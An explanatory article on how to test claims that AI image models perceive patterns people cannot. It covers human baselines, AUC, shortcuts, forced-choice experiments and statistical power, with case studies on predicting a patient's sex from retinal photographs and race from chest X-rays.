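# Checking Claims That an AI System Perceives Patterns People Cannot

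## What it means for a machine to perceive more than people do

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence in which computers classify images, sounds and other recordings. Most current systems are neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through examples. Nobody writes down the rules a trained network uses to tell a cat from a dog, so a network can come to depend on features of its input that its developers did not choose and may not know about. Some networks make distinctions that human experts have no method for making, such as telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. People have made similar claims about X-rays, heart recordings, chess positions and unsigned texts.

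People often call this "superhuman perception", but the phrase is vague unless it is clear which people the model is being compared with. In a testable definition, a model has superhuman perception on a task if it reliably tells apart inputs that a stated group of people, tested under stated conditions, can tell apart only much less reliably or not at all.

An overseer, meaning the person or body that must decide whether to believe such a claim, has three questions to answer. Is there a signal in the data, meaning any regularity in the input that carries information about the thing to be predicted? Is it the signal the claim describes? Are people really unable to detect it? The overseer usually cannot answer these questions by looking at the data, because people do not see the supposed signal, and this limits what any judge can certify.

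### Which people, under which conditions

Human results are often missing from the comparison. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers that introduce tests of question answering about images. Of these, 52 report no human score, and only one states a time limit for the people who took the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists other common faults, including small samples of whoever was available and different questions for people and for models.

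Test conditions can determine whether a model outscores people. Kang and colleagues asked people 960 questions about images under two conditions. People got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first score but only 6 beat the second.

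Even when participants are not hurried, a test can understate what people can perceive. The makers of V*, a set of questions about small details in large pictures, had published a human score of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' unhurried participants scored only 60.6% on a sample of the same questions, probably because they saw each picture at a fixed size on a screen and could not zoom in. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models of the same general type answered correctly, while at most two of five people did in any condition. Magnifying the picture could have closed that gap, so the result alone does not show that the models detect what human eyes cannot.

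*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sensibly proposes that people get the same instructions, response format and tools as the model. It also proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a claim about general ability but sets the bar too low for a claim about medical images, because trained specialists may see patterns that most adults miss. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) tested radiologists and untrained observers on the same kinds of mammogram, and the radiologists did better.

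Radiologists can also tell normal and abnormal images apart without knowing what the difference is. In an experiment by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists who saw mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds sorted normal from abnormal better than chance, but did no better than chance when asked to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a later study in which 23 breast specialists saw 200 mammograms for half a second each and rated them from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal). Forty of the images came from women who later developed cancer but had no visible sign of it at the time. On the whole, the specialists rated these images slightly higher than images from women who stayed healthy. Similarly, a model that outputs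 "female" for a retinal image has made a distinction, but its output doesn't identify the feature behind it.

### How to read a score

Researchers score a model by checking its prediction for each input against a label, which is the recorded answer, such as a later diagnosis. They also need to know the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 50% with two equally common answers and 25% with four. Plain accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a program that always outputs "healthy" is right 95% of the time without detecting anything.

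For this reason many medical studies report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three patients who have a disease, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three who don't. There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The 0.9 is higher than all three healthy patients' scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two of them. The sick patient therefore has the higher score in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

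The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a radiologist who rates everything too harshly is not penalized. In Brennan and colleagues' study, the median AUC was about 0.81 for mammograms showing a cancer and about 0.56 for those taken before any sign was visible. The AUC also puts people and models on one scale. If an experimenter repeatedly shows someone a random positive case next to a random negative one and asks which is which, the share of right answers is the human counterpart of the AUC.

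What the AUC leaves out is where the information comes from.

### Why a high score is not enough

A model can memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on held-out data, which they set aside before training. A score well above chance on enough held-out data shows that the inputs contain some signal, but not what that signal is.

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) tested how well people and a standard image network could tell closed outlines from open ones. Each picture showed a main outline in black on a grey background, with stray lines scattered around it as a distraction. Psychologists think people solve this task by following the outline as a whole. People got 88.39% right, while the network, after training on such pictures, got 99.95% right on new ones. Judged only by these scores, the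 network grasped closed shapes better than people did.

The researchers then changed the width or colour of the lines, neither of which affects closure, and the network's accuracy fell to chance or close to it. People scored 90.52% when the lines were white instead of black. Whatever the network had learned depended on how the training pictures looked.

To find out what else could separate the two kinds of picture, Funke and colleagues trained a second network that could use only patches 33 pixels across, in pictures 256 pixels wide. No patch that small contains the whole outline, yet this network still reached almost 90%. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect a model's output, highlighted the loose ends of short lines. They had drawn every stray line with segments of at least 32 pixels, so a short segment with a loose end almost always belonged to an open outline.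 A shortcut is a signal like this one, which predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the property the model is said to detect.

However, the saliency map described only the second network, and the first seems to have worked differently. The first network did well on a set of pictures in which short stray lines hid the loose-end cue, while the second failed on the same set. A saliency map can suggest an explanation, but someone still has to change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes.

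Held-out data don't protect against shortcuts, because they usually come from the same source as the training data. The new pictures on which the network scored 99.95% had the same line widths and stray lines as the old ones. External validation is a harder test, in which researchers try the finished model, unchanged, on data from places or people not used to build it. For a medical model, that means another hospital, with different machines and patients. If the model passes, the signal it relies on is also present in the new data, but that signal may still be a shortcut if both hospitals follow the same practice.

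Shortcuts often come from a confounder, a third factor linked to both the input and the label. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. How ill a patient is would then affect both the look of the image and the later diagnosis, so a model could predict the diagnosis fairly well by recognising the machine. The correlation would be real and the score accurate, but the claim that the model detects disease in the lungs would be false.

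Researchers can check such a claim with a negative control, a test the model should fail if the claim is true. If a model is supposed to read a disease from an image, they can ask it to predict something the image cannot plausibly reveal, or they can take the image away. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, includes a check without images. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 2 of 85 puzzles when given only the questions. If it had solved 40, that would have meant the wording was revealing the answers and the test was a poor measure of vision.

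### Asking people in a way that lets them answer

Researchers most often go wrong when they test whether people can detect the signal. The obvious method, showing people the input and asking what they notice, underestimates what they can detect. People perceive more than they can put into words, and an open question leaves them to decide how sure they must be before they mention something. A forced-choice test removes that decision because the experimenter requires people to pick from a fixed set of answers and counts how often they are right.

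Garbled speech shows how much this can change. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a way to strip a spoken command of the sound features that a speech-recognition program does not use. The program still recognised the command, but no human listener could write it down, and the researchers described such clips as unintelligible to people. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) made new clips with the same code, but asked listeners to choose between two options instead of writing down what they heard, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments, and about three quarters passed the attention and sound checks.

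In the first experiment, listeners heard the same clip forwards and backwards and picked the one that contained English. They were right 70.6% of the time (63.8% in a repeat with clearer instructions). In the second, they heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was speech, and were right 62.2% of the time. Listeners could have relied on rhythm alone in both experiments, so the third tested whether they could make out content. They heard a familiar phrase with its last word cut off, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and chose the correct ending from two options 67.6% of the time. Seeing "milk" might have helped them hear the rest, so the fourth experiment showed the endings only after the clip had finished. Accuracy was 67.8%, and 69.8% on trials where people played the clip just once. The fifth used sums such as "six minus two", in which every word matters, and listeners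 chose the right answer 64.6% of the time. They did no worse, at 67.8%, on sums where hearing only "plus" or "minus" would have made the wrong answer seem more likely.

So people did get something from the clips, although they had scored 0% on the free test. But the phrases with missing endings came from the 20 clips that earlier listeners had classified best, and getting two thirds right on a two-way choice falls far short of transcribing speech. The experiments refute the claim that people get nothing from the clips, but not the claim that the program does much better than people. Doing much better still counts as superhuman perception by the definition above.

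Forced choice has its own weakness, because the result can depend on which wrong options the experimenter offers. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used it on pictures that look like abstract patterns but that a network confidently labels as everyday objects, and reported that people could anticipate the network's labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, repeated the task with ten of those pictures and four options each, so that chance was 25%. With wrong options drawn at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The researchers then chose wrong options that shared the picture's obvious features, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano". Agreement dropped to 28.5%, which showed that people had mostly been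 ruling out bad answers.

The objection is weaker where the label has only two values, such as a patient's sex or the presence or absence of a tumour, because the experimenter does not select the wrong answers, though they still select the cases. Differences in practice can also make the comparison unfair. A network may have trained on many thousands of labelled examples, so a person who sees the task for the first time, without feedback, is at a disadvantage unrelated to eyesight.

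### How many trials it takes

Suppose a person makes 100 two-way choices and gets 54 right. Guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so 54 is less than one standard deviation above chance. A pure guesser does that well or better about one time in four. If the person instead makes 1,000 choices and gets 540 right, the standard deviation is about 15.8 and the result is about 2.5 standard deviations above chance. A guesser would do that well or better about once in 160 attempts. Both scores are 54%, but only the longer test gives good reason to think the person perceives something.

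A researcher who stopped after 100 trials, with 54 correct, could truthfully report "no significant difference from chance". That is a much weaker claim than "people cannot do it", since 54 out of 100 is also compatible with a true success rate of 63%. To beat chance by the usual standard (a result that guessing would produce less than 5% of the time), a person needs at least 59 correct out of 100, and someone whose true rate is 54% scores that high only about 18% of the time.

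Psychologists have often mistaken a short test's failure to detect recognition for evidence that people cannot recognise a pattern. In a common experiment, people search for a letter T among Ls and get faster when some layouts repeat, but a short quiz afterwards seems to show that they cannot recognise the repeated layouts. Researchers took this as evidence of unconscious learning. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015) collected 181 analyses of such quizzes in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*. Of these, 78.5% found no significant difference from chance, yet when they pooled the quizzes that reported enough detail, people did recognise the layouts somewhat better than chance. Many of the quizzes had been too short. In one experiment they cite, recognition could not be distinguished from guessing after 24 trials but could be after 96.

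Patterns that sway a network can have very small effects on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) changed photographs by at most 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, in a pattern designed to push networks towards a wrong category. They showed people two such versions of one photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose in the networks' direction on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A study needs nearly 4,000 choices to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small, and this one had hundreds of participants. A network that had not been used to design the changes went the same way 85.3% of the time. People can therefore perceive these changes, but so much less reliably than the network that it is still fair to call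 the network "superhuman".

A group average can also be misleading. If half the participants are right 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the average is 50%, even though all of them can tell the inputs apart. Some of those who score 10% may have mixed up the buttons. In *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend running two tests, one on the group's average and one that detects individuals who differ from chance in either direction.

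### Current models perceive unevenly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to judge claims about a model's perception by its general capability. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models tested, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Across all 18, though, errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

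The 73% figure needs careful interpretation because an AI model sorted the errors by cause (though a second model arrived at 72%), the weaker models made most of the errors, and the test includes only questions that at least one model got wrong during drafting. The contrast with people is harder to explain away. On the candidate questions, people were most accurate in the visual category, at 84%, and less accurate in mathematics and reasoning, whereas models were most accurate in mathematics, at 98%, and least accurate in vision, at 83%. Longer reasoning hardly helped with vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of question groups it answered correctly every time rose by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

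Other tests from 2026 found larger gaps. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, from July, the best model solved 10.6% of the puzzles and people solved 96.1%. In *HumanSightBench*, which includes newer models, counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% and was low even for models with better overall scores.

None of this counts against the claim that some network can tell a man's retina from a woman's. In Kelly and colleagues' data, models tended to do worst on the kinds of question that people found easiest (a correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds), so skill at one visual task is weak evidence of skill at another. A model that miscounts mugs may still detect something in a medical scan that no doctor has noticed, and the ability to prove theorems doesn't guarantee that a model can do so. An overseer has to test each claim on the inputs it is about.

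## Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors have been able to look at the living retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s, but they never learned to tell a man's from a woman's. The usual picture of the retina is called a fundus photograph. It shows blood vessels spreading out from the optic disc, a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and curving around the macula, the area that gives sharp central vision. At the centre of the macula is a small pit, the fovea.

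In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google (2017) investigated whether photographs of the retina could help to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. They trained networks to predict facts that doctors enter into risk calculators, such as age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. The predictions of age were off by 3.26 years on average. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, revealing a sex difference the team had not been looking for.

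The 1.78 million training photographs came from two sources. UK Biobank is a health study of British volunteers, mostly white, who were all photographed with the same model of camera. EyePACS is an American service that screens people with diabetes. Its patients were mostly Hispanic, and its cameras varied. The network's AUC was 0.97 on new patients from each source, which makes it unlikely that it depended on a quirk of one camera or one population. But both sources had also supplied training data, so this was not external validation.

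Poplin and colleagues also had no human baseline, because they did not ask any doctor to guess a patient's sex. People believed doctors couldn't do it because none of them did. Three ophthalmologists (eye doctors) took part, but only to describe saliency maps. Without knowing what the maps were meant to explain, they agreed that the optic disc stood out in 78% of the maps for sex and the vessels in 71%. The team made the maps with smaller, weaker networks that it had trained separately, so they may not describe the network that scored 0.97. The maps also didn't show how a man's optic disc differs from a woman's. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that ophthalmologists' guesses ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara.

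### Why other networks scored lower

*Deep Learning Algorithms for Screening and Diagnosis of Systemic Diseases*, a systematic review, reports AUCs of 0.85 to 0.97 for networks that predict sex from the eye, but some networks have scored much lower. In the best replication, *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction* (2020), Kim, Noh and colleagues in South Korea reported AUCs above 0.96 even after evening out the overall colour and contrast of each photograph. One of their tests was probably too easy, because they divided photographs rather than patients between training and testing, so the network may have been trained on other photographs of the same eyes. But the AUC stayed high in groups with high blood pressure, diabetes or a history of smoking, whose photographs they had kept out of training.

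Part of the spread comes from the amount of training data. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 with about a tenth as many photographs as Google, using a commercial tool that requires no programming. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, had about 2,500 photographs and reached 0.72 at best. A low score from a small training set is weak evidence of how much information the photographs contain, because the network may have had too few examples to learn from.

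Accuracy also depends on which patients are photographed. Korot and colleagues' network was right for 86.5% of photographs from UK Biobank and for 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera and treats many people with serious eye disease. Among the 144 Moorfields photographs without disease at the fovea, accuracy was 85.4%, about the same as in UK Biobank. Among the 108 with such disease, it was 69.4%. The drop at Moorfields therefore seems to be due almost entirely to eye disease rather than to the change of hospital and camera. Korot and colleagues infer that the network relies on the fovea, which is plausible, but a network trained on largely healthy volunteers might also do badly on diseased eyes just because they look different from the eyes in its training photographs.

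*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports the hardest of these tests, which used photographs from a Swiss eye clinic without excluding any for disease or blur. The AUC fell to 0.80. Munk and colleagues then checked 260 of the network's answers by hand. It was correct on 145 of the 206 photographs where the optic disc and macula were visible (70%), but on only 25 of the 54 where they were not (46%). They concluded that the network can do no better than guess without these two landmarks. Fifty-four photographs are too few to show that, because 25 correct answers are compatible with a true rate of almost 60%.

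*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test in Singapore, with an AUC of 0.87 per photograph and 0.94 per person, and lower scores for people over 65. On 649 photographs in which the optic disc was out of view, the AUC fell to 0.69. This supports a weaker conclusion, that much of the signal lies in or near the disc and some lies elsewhere. The drop also counts against the mascara theory, because make-up on the lashes would affect a photograph wherever the camera was pointing, and a network that relied on it should have done nearly as well without the disc in view.

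### From saliency maps to a fifteen-minute lesson

These results locate the signal without describing it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to describe it in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, using saliency maps only as a source of guesses. Their work had four phases, followed by a teaching experiment.

In the first phase, the researchers trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes so that the network couldn't rely on signs of diseases more common in one sex. With fewer than 5,000 photographs, the network reached a modest AUC of 0.66 on test photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on those from Vancouver General Hospital. As a negative control, they trained a copy of the network on the same photographs with the labels "male" and "female" shuffled. Its AUCs were 0.48 and 0.42, no better than guessing.

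The second phase produced hypotheses. Saliency maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea in both men and women. Because these maps show only location, the researchers also had a program alter photographs so that the network rated them as more male or more female. Generative morphing, a later technique, does this while keeping the picture realistic. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like vessels and a sharper optic disc. From such pictures, the researchers hypothesized 14 measurable differences, including that men's vessels have more branches and men's discs are brighter.

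In the third phase they measured all 14 on 100 photographs that had played no part in training, and reported significant differences for nine. Men's discs turned out to be neither brighter nor sharper at the edge, although the altered pictures had suggested both. In the fourth phase they measured the nine again on 400 more photographs and corrected for the number of tests. Five differences survived:

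- Men's vessels had more branching points.
- They had more branches.
- Their total length was greater.
- They covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the side of the temple.
- The ring of retina around the optic disc was darker in men.

The size of the disc, the size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea and two other measures of vessel coverage failed.

The second round of measurement also showed how much the first had overestimated the differences. Researchers often express a difference between two groups as d, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For the number of branches, d fell from 1.07 in the third phase to 0.27 in the fourth, and for disc size it fell from 0.71 to 0.12. The differences in total vessel length and vessel coverage only just passed the statistical test, which makes them the least secure. The test also treats every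 photograph as independent, although the 500 photographs in these two phases came from about 370 people, some of whom contributed both eyes.

Even the differences that remained are small. The largest, in the number of branching points, had a Cohen's d of 0.30. Someone shown one retina from a random man and one from a random woman, who always guessed that the one with more branching points was the man's, would be right about 58% of the time.

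Delavari and colleagues then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with fundus photographs. Before the lesson, each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, and picked the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the novices 52.0%. The ophthalmologists' true average probably lay between 49% and 54%. Because this was a forced-choice test with thousands of answers, it gives much better evidence about what people could already see than the absence of any known sign does. The lesson took about 15 minutes and included a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists then scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%.

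The paper gives the ophthalmologists' improvement as d = 2.63, which is very large by the standards of psychology. The figure measures their gain of 14 percentage points against the differences between ophthalmologists, which were small because nearly everyone started close to 50%. It shows that the lesson worked for almost all of them, though they still got one pair in three wrong.

If anything, 66% is surprisingly high. By a rough calculation, a person who measured all five features exactly and gave each the right weight would be right on about 65% of pairs. That calculation assumes the features are independent, but three of them measure the same vessels, so they can't be. People may have picked up further cues during the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have differed more than the 400 photographs did. We can't tell which from the experiment, because everyone got both the presentation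 and the practice.

*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) later applied the first half of the method to people with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the vessels of the retina. The researchers matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, and their two networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. This time the saliency maps differed by sex, highlighting the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. These differences would matter for treatment, but the researchers have not measured either one on fresh photographs. In their earlier study, nine of the 14 ideas drawn from saliency maps failed that test.

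### Measuring the retina by hand

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), a Japanese group, had started instead from features that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure. Dieck and colleagues were replying to their article, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, and used the same title. The Japanese group photographed the right eyes of 112 healthy young adults and measured the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina around it, which took an expert about ten minutes per photograph. They then combined the measurements using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each measurement and adds up the results.

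The AUC was 0.78. The paper calls this an "accuracy rate" of 77.9%, which invites confusion, since 68% of the volunteers were men.

An advantage of this approach is that anatomy can explain the measurements. Men's retinas were redder, probably because the layer behind the retina is thinner in men and its large vessels show through. In women, the arteries on the temple side ran closer to the macula. Yamashita and colleagues attribute this to eye shape, because women's eyes are narrower than men's eyes of the same front-to-back length, more like a rugby ball. The volunteers were young and mostly short-sighted, so the exact weights may not apply to other people. But the retina around the disc reflected less green and blue light in men, which fits the darker ring that Delavari and colleagues found in Vancouver with a different method.

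Dieck and colleagues, who used a network to look for features, also found a difference in the vessels. Their network, trained on UK Biobank, was right 82.9% of the time. They covered one small part of a photograph after another with a grey square and recorded when the network's score changed, which happened most around the optic disc. After looking through hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angle between certain vessels differed between the sexes.

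They also tested a genetic explanation. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that the network could detect. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of people with the syndrome as female, so it is not detecting the patchwork.

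Dieck and colleagues then built an online quiz on the vessel angle, with a tutorial, 50 practice photographs and 50 test photographs. About 210 people finished it and averaged 54% correct. The best scored around 70%, which is no sign of special talent, because if all 210 had a true rate of 54%, three or four of them would reach 70% on a 50-question test by luck. The quiz showed photographs one at a time, which is harder than choosing between two, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap between 54% and the 66% in Delavari and colleagues' experiment. Teaching several features seems to work better than teaching a single angle.

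Yamashita's group then studied a larger and older population, residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima aged 40 and over. With 42 measurements from each of 1,653 healthy eyes, the AUC rose slightly, to 0.80. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, turned the output of this regression into a "fundus sex index" that runs from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with wide overlap. The researchers used the index to check whether the differences between men's and women's retinas merely reflect body size. Within each sex, the index was practically unrelated to height and only weakly related to the length of the eye.

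In the most recent study of the index, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026), sex confounded the comparison between smokers and non-smokers. Smokers had more masculine retinas, with an index of 0.39 against 0.57 for non-smokers, because 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women did. Within each sex, smokers and non-smokers hardly differed. Someone who knew only a person's sex could identify smokers on Kumejima with an AUC of 0.78, so a network that appeared to detect smoking there might be detecting only sex.

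The same study found a more feminine index in women with high blood pressure or diabetes than in other women. But only 27 women had diabetes, and when the researchers analyzed all the factors together, only sex was still significantly related to the index.

### Untaught or invisible?

In 100 random pairs of one man and one woman, Google's network would get about 3 wrong, the regression on Kumejima about 20, and people who had taken Delavari and colleagues' lesson about 34. The studies used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain. The features researchers have named account for a good part of the signal but leave a large part unexplained. Yamashita and colleagues accept that their 42 measurements may be missing something, and Dieck and colleagues suspect features that are "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

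Some of the gap may come from combining clues rather than seeing them. A person can see and mark every feature in the Japanese regression on a photograph. No single measurement separates the sexes well, and the regression does better than trained people partly because it can weigh 42 weak clues at once. A network can weigh many more, so it could outperform every ophthalmologist even if they could see every detail it uses.

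For the part that people did learn, "people cannot see it" was wrong from the start. The vessels had been in plain view, and the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage over novices because nobody had told either group what to look for. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the sexing of day-old chicks, long regarded as a skill that takes years to acquire. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar showed in an earlier experiment that novices could match professionals once someone had pointed out the feature that mattered. Finding the feature was the hard part. (Researchers have since tried to pass a machine's knowledge to chess grandmasters in a similar way.)

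Even Delavari and colleagues' small network counts as superhuman when compared with ophthalmologists who have had no lesson. It had an AUC of 0.73 on the hospital photographs, while they scored 52%. Its lead over the same ophthalmologists was slim a quarter of an hour later, after their lesson, and it scored no higher than they did on the public collection. Google's network remains far ahead of both groups. Anyone claiming superhuman perception therefore has to state who the people in the comparison were and what they had been taught.

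Korot and colleagues argue that people cannot see the remaining signal, citing 714 photographs that had failed a quality check by specialists. Their network was still right on 77.0% of them, and they suggest that it used variations in brightness too subtle for people. But a photograph that failed the check because it was too blurred to show tiny spots of bleeding may still show the disc and the large vessels well enough. Nobody asked people to judge the patients' sex from those photographs. People in these studies also had at most 50 practice examples with feedback, whereas Google's network had 1.78 million. Until someone trains people for weeks instead of minutes, the results can't show how much of the remaining gap people could learn to close.

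## Telling a patient's race from an X-ray

An X-ray image records how much radiation passes through the body. Bone stops most of it and looks white, the air in the lungs stops little and looks black, and muscle, fat and fluid look grey. Skin colour makes no visible difference, and radiologists know of no sign that separates one racial group from another. Yet Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that standard image networks could tell Asian, Black and White patients apart with few errors. They tested a series of explanations and found none sufficient. Researchers eventually found vessels and colours to measure in the retina, but they have not yet found comparable features for race in X-rays.

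The chest X-rays came from three American collections: MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital (53,073 patients); CheXpert, from Stanford (65,400); and one from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). The label was each patient's self-reported race. Gichoya and colleagues left out groups with too few patients, as well as Hispanic patients, whom the hospitals had recorded inconsistently. They treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. Racial identity may correlate with body build, illness, income, choice of hospital or the way staff take the picture, so a network that detects any of these could predict the label.

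The researchers measured how well a network separated each group's members from everyone else. When they tested a network from one hospital on another hospital's chest X-rays, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. (The article's summary gives 0.91 to 0.99, but the top figure comes from a test within Emory.) Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 at other hospitals, and from mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.66, but used only 1,296 X-rays. The external tests make it very unlikely that the networks depended on a quirk of one hospital, though they can't exclude a shortcut that all three hospitals share.

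### Testing one explanation at a time

Gichoya and colleagues tested some explanations by predicting race from the suspected factor alone, without the image. A high score would have made that factor a plausible explanation. They tested others by removing the factor from the images and training a new network on what was left. In those tests, a sharp drop in the score would have supported the explanation.

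The researchers first tested whether the networks were using body build to identify race. If they were, a patient's body-mass index (weight divided by height squared) should also predict race well, but its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. The networks also did about as well as usual among patients of similar body-mass index, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99.

Disease was another possible explanation, because some heart conditions are more common among Black Americans. But the 14 diagnostic labels attached to each X-ray predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61. On X-rays labelled "no finding", the image network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.95, so it didn't need visible disease. A network trained on data in which every racial group had the same mix of diseases fits this conclusion less well, because its AUC was only 0.75. The article lists this figure without discussing it.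 Balancing the groups may have left too few images to learn from, or disease may matter more than the labels suggest.

Factors that predict race weakly on their own might still predict it well together, so the team combined age, sex, disease and body build. The AUC rose to 0.65, while networks given the images scored above 0.95.

Bone density seemed a promising explanation because Black patients have denser bones on average, and denser bone is whiter on an X-ray. The researchers capped the brightness of every picture at 60% of the maximum, which turned the whitest areas a flat grey. Networks trained on these pictures still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.95. This rules out the whiteness of bone as a necessary clue, but not the shape of bone. The researchers also had no way to check how much bone was still visible.

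Next they tested whether the signal was in broad shapes or fine texture. Any picture can be broken down into slow waves, which carry the broad shapes, and rapid waves, which carry edges and texture. Keeping only the slow waves blurs the picture, and keeping only the rapid ones leaves faint outlines and texture. Blurring should have ruined the networks' performance if they depended on texture, and removing the slow waves should have ruined it if they depended on the shape of the body. Performance held up in both cases until the filtering was extreme. The networks could still tell race from some pictures with the slow waves removed that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays.

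*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports results for networks given X-rays filtered to a narrow band of spatial frequencies, so that only detail within a certain range of sizes remained. In five bands that did not overlap, the AUC for identifying White patients was between 0.84 and 0.87, compared with 0.94 for the unfiltered images. In a sixth band, which contained the finest detail, it was 0.75. Even images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels gave AUCs of 0.63 to 0.66.

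To test whether the clue was in one place, such as the marker that technicians put in a corner of the picture, the team divided each X-ray into nine equal squares. Blanking out any one of them left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, so no single marker can account for the result. The team also trained networks on one square alone. In the figures from Banerjee and colleagues, only the three squares in the top row came close to the whole image, at 0.87 or 0.88. The middle row scored 0.81 to 0.82, and the bottom row 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75. Gichoya and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the result when they write that one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole.

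Finally, a hospital might use different machines for different groups of patients, for instance because the groups come through different departments. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment, or a single hospital site, still predicted race well. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), using only images from one model of scanner, taken at one voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. The AUC was 0.99, the same as without these restrictions.

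### Why elimination left the question open

Researchers can test only the explanations they think of, and the tests often used crude measures of those. Body-mass index is one number, and two people with the same BMI can differ in shoulder width and in where they carry fat. The AUC of 0.55 is therefore evidence about the BMI in the medical record, and much weaker evidence about body build as it appears on an X-ray. The 14 yes-or-no disease labels have the same limitation.

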